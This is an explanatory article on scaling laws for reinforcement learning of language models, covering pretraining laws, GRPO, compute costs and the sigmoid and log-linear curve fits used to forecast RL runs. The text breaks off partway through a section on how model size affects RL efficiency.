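# Scaling laws for reinforcement learning and the economics of training frontier AI models

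## What is a scaling law, and why does reinforcement learning need its own?

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A modern model has billions of them. Developers train the most capable models, called frontier models, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. A shorter stage of fine-tuning on worked examples usually comes in between.

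Researchers measure the computation all this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute, model size or amount of data. In *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, the machine-learning writer Cameron Wolfe says scaling laws are useful because a developer can estimate what a large run will achieve before paying for it, and can test ideas on small runs and extrapolate.

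A scaling law is usually written as a power law with a floor, L = L∞ + k/C^α. Here L is the model's prediction error, C is compute (or model size, or data), L∞ is the error that would remain however large C became, and k and α are constants fitted to experiments. On logarithmic axes, L − L∞ plotted against C is a straight line with slope −α. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats such a line as a local empirical model rather than a theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

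### The pretraining laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, set out the approach that later work followed. The team trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages and measured the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Loss fell as a power law in parameters, training tokens and compute, as long as the other two were not a bottleneck. The exponents were about 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050 respectively. Because these are small, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, and using ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. But the trends held over many orders of magnitude, and it hardly mattered whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

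Kaplan and colleagues used the same fits to work out how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, so most of any added compute should have gone into larger models. Developers acted accordingly, training GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, all on roughly 300 billion tokens.

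That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the final pretraining loss with

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. The term a/N^α is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and b/D^β the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The constants a, b, α and β come from the fit.

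The compute-optimal model is the one with the lowest L for a fixed budget. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a budget C fixes the product N × D at C/6, and a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Minimising L under that constraint gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so quadrupling the budget should double both the parameters and the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against Kaplan's 0.73. They traced much of the gap to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller as a run progresses. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary and so made data look less valuable. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

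Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at scale. They used the same amount of compute as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on over four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task they measured and, being smaller, was also cheaper to run. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser and a slightly different mix of data, and because it involves only one pair of large runs.

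The published constants had a flaw of their own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a plot in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The cause was an optimiser that had stopped too early, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed. The corrected fit is E = 1.817, a = 482, b = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and it puts the optimum at around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Putting both models into the corrected formula shows where Gopher's budget went to waste:

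| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for finite size, a/N^α | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data, b/D^β | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| Measured score on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

A difference of 0.026 in loss corresponded to a difference of more than seven points on the test. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than its fame suggests, since other work, as Besiroglu and colleagues note, has found that better data favours a lower ratio. But several independent studies support the finding that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate.

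### One step of reinforcement learning

In RL there is no text to imitate, only tasks and a way to score attempts at them. For mathematics and code the score is usually a verifiable reward, one that an automatic check computes: 1 if the final answer is right or the program passes its tests, 0 if not. Most published work on reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced the method. A step goes like this:

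1. Draw a batch of prompts from the task set.
2. Have the current model generate a group of rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt, including any reasoning that the model writes before its answer.
3. Score every rollout.
4. Compare each score with the average of its group. Rollout i, with reward rᵢ, receives the advantage (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation), and every token in the rollout carries that same value.
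5. Update the weights, so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in a single step.

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts solve a problem. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A rare success therefore gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

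GRPO uses the group average in place of the value model that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the earlier standard, trains alongside the main model to estimate how much reward to expect. The value model is typically about as large as the main model, so removing it saves memory and compute. But GRPO judges each attempt only against others at the same prompt, so, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO. The DeepSeek team used 64. Their 7-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

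### What a step costs

To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, or about 2N FLOP for a forward pass through a model of N parameters. Learning from the token also requires a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations, so pretraining takes about 6N FLOP per token. In RL, the model first generates the token and then trains on it. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 2N FLOP for generation and 6N for training, for a total of 8N per token.

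Published totals do not all follow this convention. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts 6N per processed token. Some versions of GRPO also run a frozen reference copy of the model to keep the trained one from drifting too far from it. For those, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts 10N, or 12N if the system recomputes the old probabilities separately. Generation's share of the compute can grow much larger when the system discards groups with identical rewards before training. In a run that *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports, with an 8-billion-parameter model acting as an agent, generation took 89% of the FLOP, compared with a quarter on the simple count. That share implies that the model trained on only about 4% as many tokens as it processed during generation, including the prompts and context it read.

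*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the largest open study of the subject when it appeared, uses a model with 8 billion parameters in its standard setup. Each step uses 48 prompts with 16 rollouts apiece, or 768 rollouts, and each rollout can run to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 of solution. If every rollout reached its limit, the step would produce 768 × 14,336, or about 11 million, tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, that takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, with 1.8 × 10¹⁷ for generation and 5.3 × 10¹⁷ for training. Pretraining the same model on 20 tokens per parameter would take 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about as much as 11,000 such steps.

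Most rollouts stop short of the limit, so the true token count is lower. But the compute per token is somewhat higher than 8N, because 8N leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. The compute for attention grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it at 1,024 tokens, but by their formula it adds a third to the compute per token at 16,384 tokens in a network whose internal vectors have 4,096 entries.

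FLOP counts also understate how much chip time generation takes. A model generates one token at a time and must read all its weights from memory for each one. With N weights at two bytes each, it reads 2N bytes to perform 2N FLOP, or one operation per byte. An Nvidia A100 chip needs about 156 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Training avoids this problem because the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. Generating many rollouts in parallel also lets the chip process more tokens per read, but each rollout needs its own store of intermediate results for the tokens so far. *SortedRL* (2026) describes how reading these results also uses memory bandwidth.

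The batch also shrinks as rollouts finish. In one step that *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, half the rollouts finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took 123. For most of that time, a handful of rollouts occupied hardware meant for the whole batch. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured generation at 65–72% of step time. If generation makes up a quarter of the FLOP, each FLOP of generation occupies the chips for roughly six to eight times as long as a FLOP of training. The ratio is higher if part of the remaining time goes to work other than training.

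Two studies can therefore disagree about how much compute RL takes because they measure it in different units. Khatri and colleagues report GPU-hours, the time for which chips are in use, and run generation and training on separate chips so that neither holds up the other for long. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, prefer FLOP because clock time depends on the software running a method as well as on the method itself. FLOP is a reasonable unit for comparing algorithms, but a developer's bill depends on GPU-hours.

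### Why the pretraining laws do not carry over

RL tokens can't simply be added to Hoffmann's formula as extra data, because the formula predicts a different quantity. RL studies mostly measure a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which cannot exceed 1. If a power law multiplied the pass rate by 1.5 for every tenfold increase in compute, a model would go from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to an impossible 1.125. Fitting the power law to the failure rate instead avoids this problem, but such a curve falls fastest at the start, whereas RL gains often begin slowly, speed up and then level off. Khatri and colleagues found that a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, was much more stable to fit than a power law.

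The D in the formula has no good counterpart either. Pretraining text exists before the model does, and every token of it carries a lesson whatever the model already knows. In RL the model produces its own training data, and how much of that is usable depends on its current skill. With groups of 16, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time yields 16 identical failures, and so no signal, in 85% of groups. At a 50% success rate this almost never happens. At 95% it happens again in 44% of groups, this time because every attempt succeeds. Meanwhile the tasks themselves repeat: Khatri and colleagues scale up compute by going over the same prompts many times, and they drop a prompt for good once the model passes it at least 90% of the time. One more FLOP of RL thus buys a different amount of learning at each point in the run. (How much a single rollout can teach at best is a separate matter,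 and a large part of why RL returns less per FLOP than pretraining.)

RL results also depend on the tasks. This is true of pretraining to some degree, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that their constants varied with the vocabulary and had no fundamental meaning. But they also found that when a model improved on its training text, it improved about equally on other kinds of text, so the gap between them stayed constant. Researchers have found no such regularity in RL so far. A pass rate of 0.6 means little unless we know how hard the problems are, and in some of Khatri's runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training set kept rising.

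RL starts from a pretrained model, because a randomly initialised language model would almost never produce a correct solution to reinforce. Shen and colleagues studied how the starting model affects RL by pretraining models of up to 1 billion parameters on chess games and then training them by RL on chess puzzles. At a given amount of RL compute, models with lower loss after pretraining did better, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster under RL. The researchers found the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text, though only at a single size. An RL curve measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another, and Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a "fixed model and training data".

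## What curve does performance follow as RL compute grows?

### Reinforcement learning in games

Researchers looked for RL scaling laws in games before language models, and they first struggled with what to measure. Game scores don't rise evenly with skill. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, a player earns 1 point for each enemy destroyed and another 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some ability to aim and dodge, but raising the average to 15 or 20 takes little more. A plot of average score against compute is therefore uneven, and there is no reason to expect a simple formula to fit it.

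Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) avoided this problem in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* by measuring skill in units of compute. They trained a family of networks of many sizes on the same game. A trained network's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to reach its score with a network of any size in that family. If averaging 15 points takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP, then every network that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, however much compute went into training it.

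In these units the learning curves became regular and followed a power law:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions (times the network observes the game and acts). The other symbols are fitted constants. Kaplan and colleagues had used essentially the same formula for text, with one penalty for a small network and another for too little data. Hilton and colleagues found that the formula fitted three games from the Procgen benchmark, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, if they left out the start of training.

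Training compute is proportional to N × E, so on a fixed budget a larger network again means less experience. The best N for compute C grows as C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_E)). The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for the Procgen games, about 0.76 for Dota 2 and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digits, compared with Hoffmann's 0.50 for text. These values are uncertain because Hilton's team took readings at successive points of one long run instead of training a separate run for each budget. A similar shortcut had misled Kaplan's team. Hilton and colleagues therefore leave open whether the true exponent is near 0.5 everywhere.

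The coefficients differed far more than the exponents. To be compute-optimal, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. The researchers suspected that much of this gap came from the task horizon, which is roughly the delay between an action and its reward. With a long horizon, the algorithm has to determine which of many earlier actions led to the reward.

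They tested the idea on the digits, where each answer earns its reward at once and the true horizon is a single step. They made the algorithm spread the credit for each reward over earlier answers too, across an effective span of h steps, and varied h from 1 to 256. Nearly all of that extra credit is undeserved, so it only adds noise to the updates. In their derivation, the variance of an update is approximately

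Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π scales the noise from misplaced credit. The bracket is 0 at h = 1 and about 254 at h = 256, so beyond short horizons the variance is a constant plus a term proportional to h. A batch c times as large cancels c times the variance. The number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore also be a constant plus a term proportional to h, and the measured numbers for 99% accuracy followed such a line closely, though less well at short horizons and for large networks.

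A longer horizon thus mostly multiplies the compute needed for a given level of skill, with little effect on the exponent. The fitted exponent did drift at long horizons, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to training the large networks too briefly. A more serious limitation is that each digit is independent of the last. The network's actions don't affect what it sees next, and it never has to explore to find a reward.

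Because intrinsic performance is itself an amount of compute, a developer can use a scaling law for it to decide how to divide a compute budget, but not to predict the score that budget will produce. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) instead used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Every pair of trained agents was compared on the same fixed set of levels, and the agent with the higher score on a level won it. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, a survival game. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 241 points means winning about 80% of the time.

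The Elo line, fitted to small runs, predicted results at up to 100 times the compute, but extrapolating average scores in the same way failed. Zheng's team also trained separate runs for each budget and found that the best network size, measured in FLOP per frame, grew with budget with exponents of 0.44 and 0.43, closer to one half than most of Hilton's values. But in Craftax the best size did not grow steadily at small budgets, and Zheng and colleagues argue that not every RL environment has a scaling law.

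A straight line in Elo is an S-shaped curve in win rate. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 241 points, it multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four, and odds that grow as a power of compute trace out such a curve when turned into a probability. Hilton and colleagues found the same shape in CoinRun, a Procgen game that the player simply wins or loses. With p as the success rate, the ratio of failures to successes, (1 − p)/p, fell roughly as intrinsic performance to the power 0.40 on the easy setting and 0.48 on the hard one, at success rates above two-thirds. For compute-optimal training, intrinsic performance equals compute, so the easy version becomes

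p = 1 / (1 + (C₀/C)^0.40)

where C₀ is the compute at which the formula gives a success rate of one half. The curve approaches 1 because the law allows the network to grow along with the budget. Language-model researchers usually hold the network fixed, and then the curve can level off much lower.

### A sigmoid for language models

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly training their 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They describe its progress with the formula

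R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. The team measured it every 100 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Take an illustrative run with R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 2 and C_mid = 3,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is 0.455 at 3,000 GPU-hours, 0.579 at 9,000 and 0.607 at 30,000. The first 3,000 hours buy 15.5 points, the next 6,000 buy 12.4 and the next 21,000 buy only 2.8. Rearranging the formula makes the pattern plainer:

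(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

The left side is the gain already made divided by the gain still to come. With B = 2, doubling the compute always multiplies this ratio by four. In the example, the ratio rises from 1 to 9 to 100.

Pretraining studies usually fit a power law, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. When C is far above C_mid, the sigmoid reduces to this form, with D = (A − R₀) × C_mid^B, so the two curves differ only in the early and middle parts of a run, which is where the data is. Fitting a power law requires leaving out the early measurements, and even the team's longest run had only about 75 measurements to fit. When they fitted a power law to that run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the real curve levelled off near 0.65. The power law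 gave the right ceiling only when fitted late in the run, for example between 30,000 and 60,000 hours, when a forecast is much less useful.

The sigmoid fits poorly at the start of training. Over roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, the pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly, and Khatri and colleagues normally leave this stretch out of the fit. In their stable runs, the choice of fitting range made little difference. For the longest run, ceilings fitted over various ranges all fell between 0.645 and 0.655.

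That longest run was the main test of the formula. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, continued training to 100,000, and found the later measurements close to the prediction. They did the same with Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continuing to 45,000.

For the 8-billion-parameter run, the fitted values were C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70. On that curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about 3 points, whatever pass rate the model started from. By the same arithmetic, Scout's extension could add up to about 6. The experiment is good evidence that the curve flattens where the sigmoid puts the plateau, which is useful because a power law fitted to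 the same data gives a plateau of 1.0. It is much weaker evidence that a short run can predict a large gain.

To estimate the error on A, the fitted performance ceiling, Khatri and colleagues trained the same recipe three times. The ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, and the team adopted ±0.02 as a margin. Two methods whose ceilings differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 can't be ranked on that evidence alone. The margin covers only random variation between runs, since all three used the same model, problems and settings.

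### Which choices move the ceiling

Much of the 400,000 GPU-hours went to comparing ways of doing RL. The resulting recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods. The team chose most of its components by adding them one at a time to a simpler recipe resembling GRPO, fitting the sigmoid and comparing the results.

| Part of ScaleRL | What it does | Effect in the early comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO loss | Caps the weight of a token whose probability has changed a lot, where the clipping in GRPO can ignore it altogether | Much higher ceiling than with the loss from DAPO, a GRPO variant |
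| 32-bit precision in the last layer | Reduces rounding differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Dropping groups with identical rewards | Averages the update over informative prompts only | Higher ceiling |
| Retiring prompts at a 90% pass rate | Stops spending compute on problems the model has mastered | Higher ceiling |
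| PipelineRL | Sends new weights to the generating chips at once, even in the middle of a rollout | Similar or slightly higher ceiling, much better efficiency |
| Averaging the loss by prompt | Gives every prompt equal weight | Highest ceiling of three options |
| Normalising advantages over the whole batch | Divides by the spread of the whole batch, not of each group | Little difference |
| Forced interruptions | Cut off overlong reasoning and make the model answer | Compared only within the finished recipe, where a length penalty did no better |

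Numerical precision matters a lot because generation and training run on different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, so a rounding error distorts what the model learns from that token. The mismatch is worst in the last layer, which produces the probabilities. Calculating that layer with 32-bit numbers reduces the mismatch.

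According to the paper's summary, loss type and precision change the performance ceiling, while loss averaging, advantage normalisation, the choice of prompts and the handling of slightly outdated rollouts mainly change how fast the model reaches it. But retiring easy prompts raised the fitted ceiling in the paper's own comparison. The paper also contradicts itself on PipelineRL, which mainly affects efficiency according to the abstract but also affects the ceiling according to an appendix.

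Then the team started from the complete recipe, changed one choice at a time back to its older version, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time all the ceilings fell within the ±0.02 margin, including those for the old loss and the old precision. Only efficiency differed noticeably, with B at 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO's loss. Going from half of the eventual gain to 90% of it takes 9^(1/B) times the compute, which is 3.0 times for CISPO and 3.5 times for DAPO's loss.

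The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 is therefore the effect of precision in one recipe, and the effect may differ in others. Khatri and colleagues still keep the 32-bit layer because it stabilises other losses and also helped when they trained Scout. The early comparisons also used shorter runs, of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours at first and up to about 7,000 as the recipe became more stable. Under the constants fitted to the finished recipe (C_mid = 2,542 and B = 1.92), a run has made about 70% of its gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, so a ceiling fitted that early is still partly a guess.

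The formula also applies only while training remains stable. The team's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. With the standard batch of 768 rollouts, runs typically became unstable once 10–15% of rollouts were cut off this way. A sigmoid fitted to the stable part of such a run would not predict the collapse.

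The law helps a developer choose between methods. A method with a high B and a low A looks better in a short trial but ends up worse in a long run, and fitting both constants can reveal this before the long run begins. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), an article in a newsletter on AI research, contrasts this with pretraining, where scaling laws help developers choose the model size and data for a run they cannot rehearse. In RL, the law helps them pick the algorithm that will get the most out of a base model they already have.

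For the same reason, an A of 0.61 applies only to one model, one set of problems and one way of training, and is not a general limit on what RL can achieve. A larger model, longer rollouts and bigger batches each raised A. The longest run had an A of 0.645, but it also used a bigger batch than the standard run, whose A was 0.61. The curve's steepness also depends on the problems. When the team trained a single model on mathematics and programming together, both pass rates followed sigmoids, but B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. By the formula, going from half to 90% of the gain took about 2.9 times the compute in mathematics and 7.5 times in code.

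### A straight line instead

Several groups dropped the ceiling in 2026 and fitted a log-linear law:

R = R₀ + b × ln(C/C_ref)

Each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, b × 0.69. C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting pass rate. Shen and colleagues used this form in their work on chess as a local approximation to the sigmoid, because the sigmoid levels off only after very long training and they could not estimate A precisely without runs that long. Only their 20-million-parameter models had enough data to fit the full sigmoid.

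Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the April announcement of a new model, gives the clearest example from a frontier developer. During RL, pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks (the share solved in one attempt, and in at least one of 16) rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also improved smoothly. But the announcement's text gives neither a formula nor the compute used per step, and a step takes more compute when the model writes longer rollouts. Meta also penalised long reasoning during this training, which at one stage made the model shorten its solutions sharply. Equal numbers of steps may therefore have used quite different amounts of compute.

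Unlike an Elo rating, a pass rate cannot rise in a straight line for ever. The earlier illustrative run shows roughly how long a straight line remains a good approximation. At C_mid, the slope of the sigmoid against ln C is B(A − R₀)/4, or 0.155. The straight line below has that slope and touches the sigmoid at 3,000 hours.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
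| 4,500 | 0.515 | 0.518 |
| 6,000 | 0.548 | 0.562 |
| 9,000 | 0.579 | 0.625 |
| 30,000 | 0.607 | 0.812 |

At twice the compute, the two curves differ by only about 1.5 points, which is within the noise of many benchmarks, but at ten times the compute they differ by 20 points.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws directly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute covered by the fit. They measured progress on public tests, including tests of code and planning, whereas Khatri's team had used held-out problems from the training set.

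Over the first 200 steps the two laws were often hard to tell apart. The paper gives an R² above 0.99 "on average" for both, where R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for. This must refer to the average score across the tests, since no single test reaches 0.99 when the compute is in GPU-hours. The values for four of the five tests show how much smoother the average is than its parts:

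| Training problems | Test | R², sigmoid | R², log-linear | Fitted ceiling, compute in GPU-hours | Fitted ceiling, compute in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 0.982 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.361 | 0.379 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench (code) | 0.881 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics | ACPBench (planning) | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.693 | 0.723 |
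| Mathematics and code | MATH500 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.466 | 0.458 |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench (code) | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.485 | 0.380 |
| Mathematics and code | ACPBench (planning) | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.762 | 0.740 |

Neither the straight line nor the sigmoid extrapolated better for both models. The model trained only on mathematics followed the line more closely up to step 350. The model trained on both kinds of problem began to level off, so the line overestimated its performance, and the sigmoid was more accurate on MATH500, AIME, ACPBench and the average. Forecasts for the mathematics tests and the average remained accurate up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but forecasts for code and planning were much less reliable.

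The fitted ceilings are not very reliable at this run length. Two of them are 1.000 only because the fit was capped there. For the second model on LiveCodeBench, the ceiling falls from 0.485 to 0.380 when the fit uses steps instead of GPU-hours, although the scores are the same. The step-based ceiling of 0.458 on AIME 2024 is below the 0.462 that the model had already scored at step 200. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as long-run limits. Khatri's ceilings are more reliable where the runs went well past C_mid, but the early comparisons between methods have some of the same weakness.

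Cheng's team also offer an explanation of why both formulas fit. In their mathematical theory, RL makes the model more likely to choose strategies that work but doesn't teach it new ones. Both a sigmoid and a straight line then approximate the rise in success over a limited stretch of training, with an error that shrinks as the square of the stretch's length. The derivation assumes a single training problem and a model whose ability to carry out its chosen strategy has stopped improving. When the probability of choosing a valid strategy rises from 65% to 95%, for example, the theory guarantees only that the error is at most 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.8 for the line. The theory explains why a good fit is easy to get, but it gives no reason to trust either curve far beyond the data.

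### Agent tasks and frontier scale

All the published curve fits for language models come from tasks that the model completes in a single response. An agent, by contrast, may take hundreds of actions, such as searching files, editing code and running tests, and learn only at the end whether it succeeded. Khatri and colleagues leave RL on such long tasks to future work. Interconnects lists very long tasks among the main gaps in their study, along with the effect of different training data and the choice of base model.

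Hilton's result on horizons is the closest thing to a prediction. If it carried over to agent tasks, a task with ten times the horizon would need up to ten times the compute to reach the same level, so C_mid would rise while B stayed roughly the same. But the digits task left out most of what makes agent work hard. An agent's early mistakes change everything that follows, and a weak agent may never succeed even by chance, which would leave it no success to learn from. Hilton's experiment also provides no evidence about where the ceiling would be.

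Running agent environments also adds to the cost of training. Hilton and colleagues extended their law to include this cost by treating the environment as N_e extra parameters, which makes the total cost proportional to (N + N_e) × E. They concluded that it is usually wasteful to train a network that costs much less to run than its environment. Neither the sigmoid nor the log-linear law has such a term. A law fitted in FLOP would leave out the time that chips spend waiting for a test suite to finish, while a law fitted in GPU-hours would include that time in C_mid, so the fitted value would change if the environment ran faster.

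Performance on agent tasks has to be measured separately, because a smooth curve on mathematics training tasks would not reveal a decline in tool use. In Cheng's experiment, 200 steps of RL on mathematics raised Qwen's score on MATH500 from 75.5% to 87.4% but lowered its score on ToolUse, a test of issuing correct calls to software tools, from 30.9% to 22.7%. In one case the model made the right call but then kept generating text, inventing the rest of the exchange and repeating itself.

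The open evidence comes from runs well below frontier scale. The longest run by Khatri et al. used 100,000 GPU-hours, the same number they report for the RL of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained on older chips. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3. Meta's curves come from a frontier developer, but they lack the figures others would need to test a forecast against them.

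RL scaling laws also extrapolate less far than pretraining laws, which predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones. The RL laws predict the later part of a run from its earlier part, on the same model, at no more than about three times the compute used to fit the curve. A developer with a new base model therefore has to start the RL run before forecasting the rest of it, unless a joint law for pretraining and RL can predict the curve in advance.

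## Within an RL budget, what is it best to spend on?

A developer with a fixed amount of compute for RL can train a larger model for fewer steps, allow longer rollouts, add new problems, attempt each problem more often, make more updates or train a critic (the value model in PPO). In most experiments so far, the best choice changed with the size of the budget, and several options that looked wasteful in short runs gave the best results in long ones.

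### A larger model

Llama-4 Scout, the larger of the two models that Khatri and colleagues trained, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many subnetworks, or experts, in a layer. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one sixth of the RL compute, and its fitted ceiling was 0.71, compared with 0.645 in the smaller model's best runs. These figures exclude pretraining. The two models also differ in architecture, so size may not explain the whole gap.

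*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by Zelin Tan and colleagues, isolates size better. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which share one architecture at seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the failure rate L on 500 held-out problems and fitted

log L = E(N) − k(N) × log C

where N is the number of parameters, C is RL compute and E(N) sets the height of the line. The slope k(N) is the learning efficiency, or how fast the failure rate falls as compute grows. It rises with model size but levels off:

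k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N₀ is the size at which k reaches half of its limit, K_max. Doubling the size from N₀ to 2N₀ raises k from 50% to 67% of the limit, while doubling it from 8N₀ to 16N₀ raises k only from 89% to 94%.

An earlier version of the paper, which stopped at 14 billion parameters, lists some of the slopes. For models without instruction tuning, k was 0.0075 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.068 at 14 billion. Ten times the compute therefore cut the small model's failure rate by about 2% and the large one's by about 14%. If the large model had failed half the problems before, it would now fail 43%. The slope did not rise steadily with model size, as it was 0.034 at 1.5 billion parameters but 0.017 at 3 billion.

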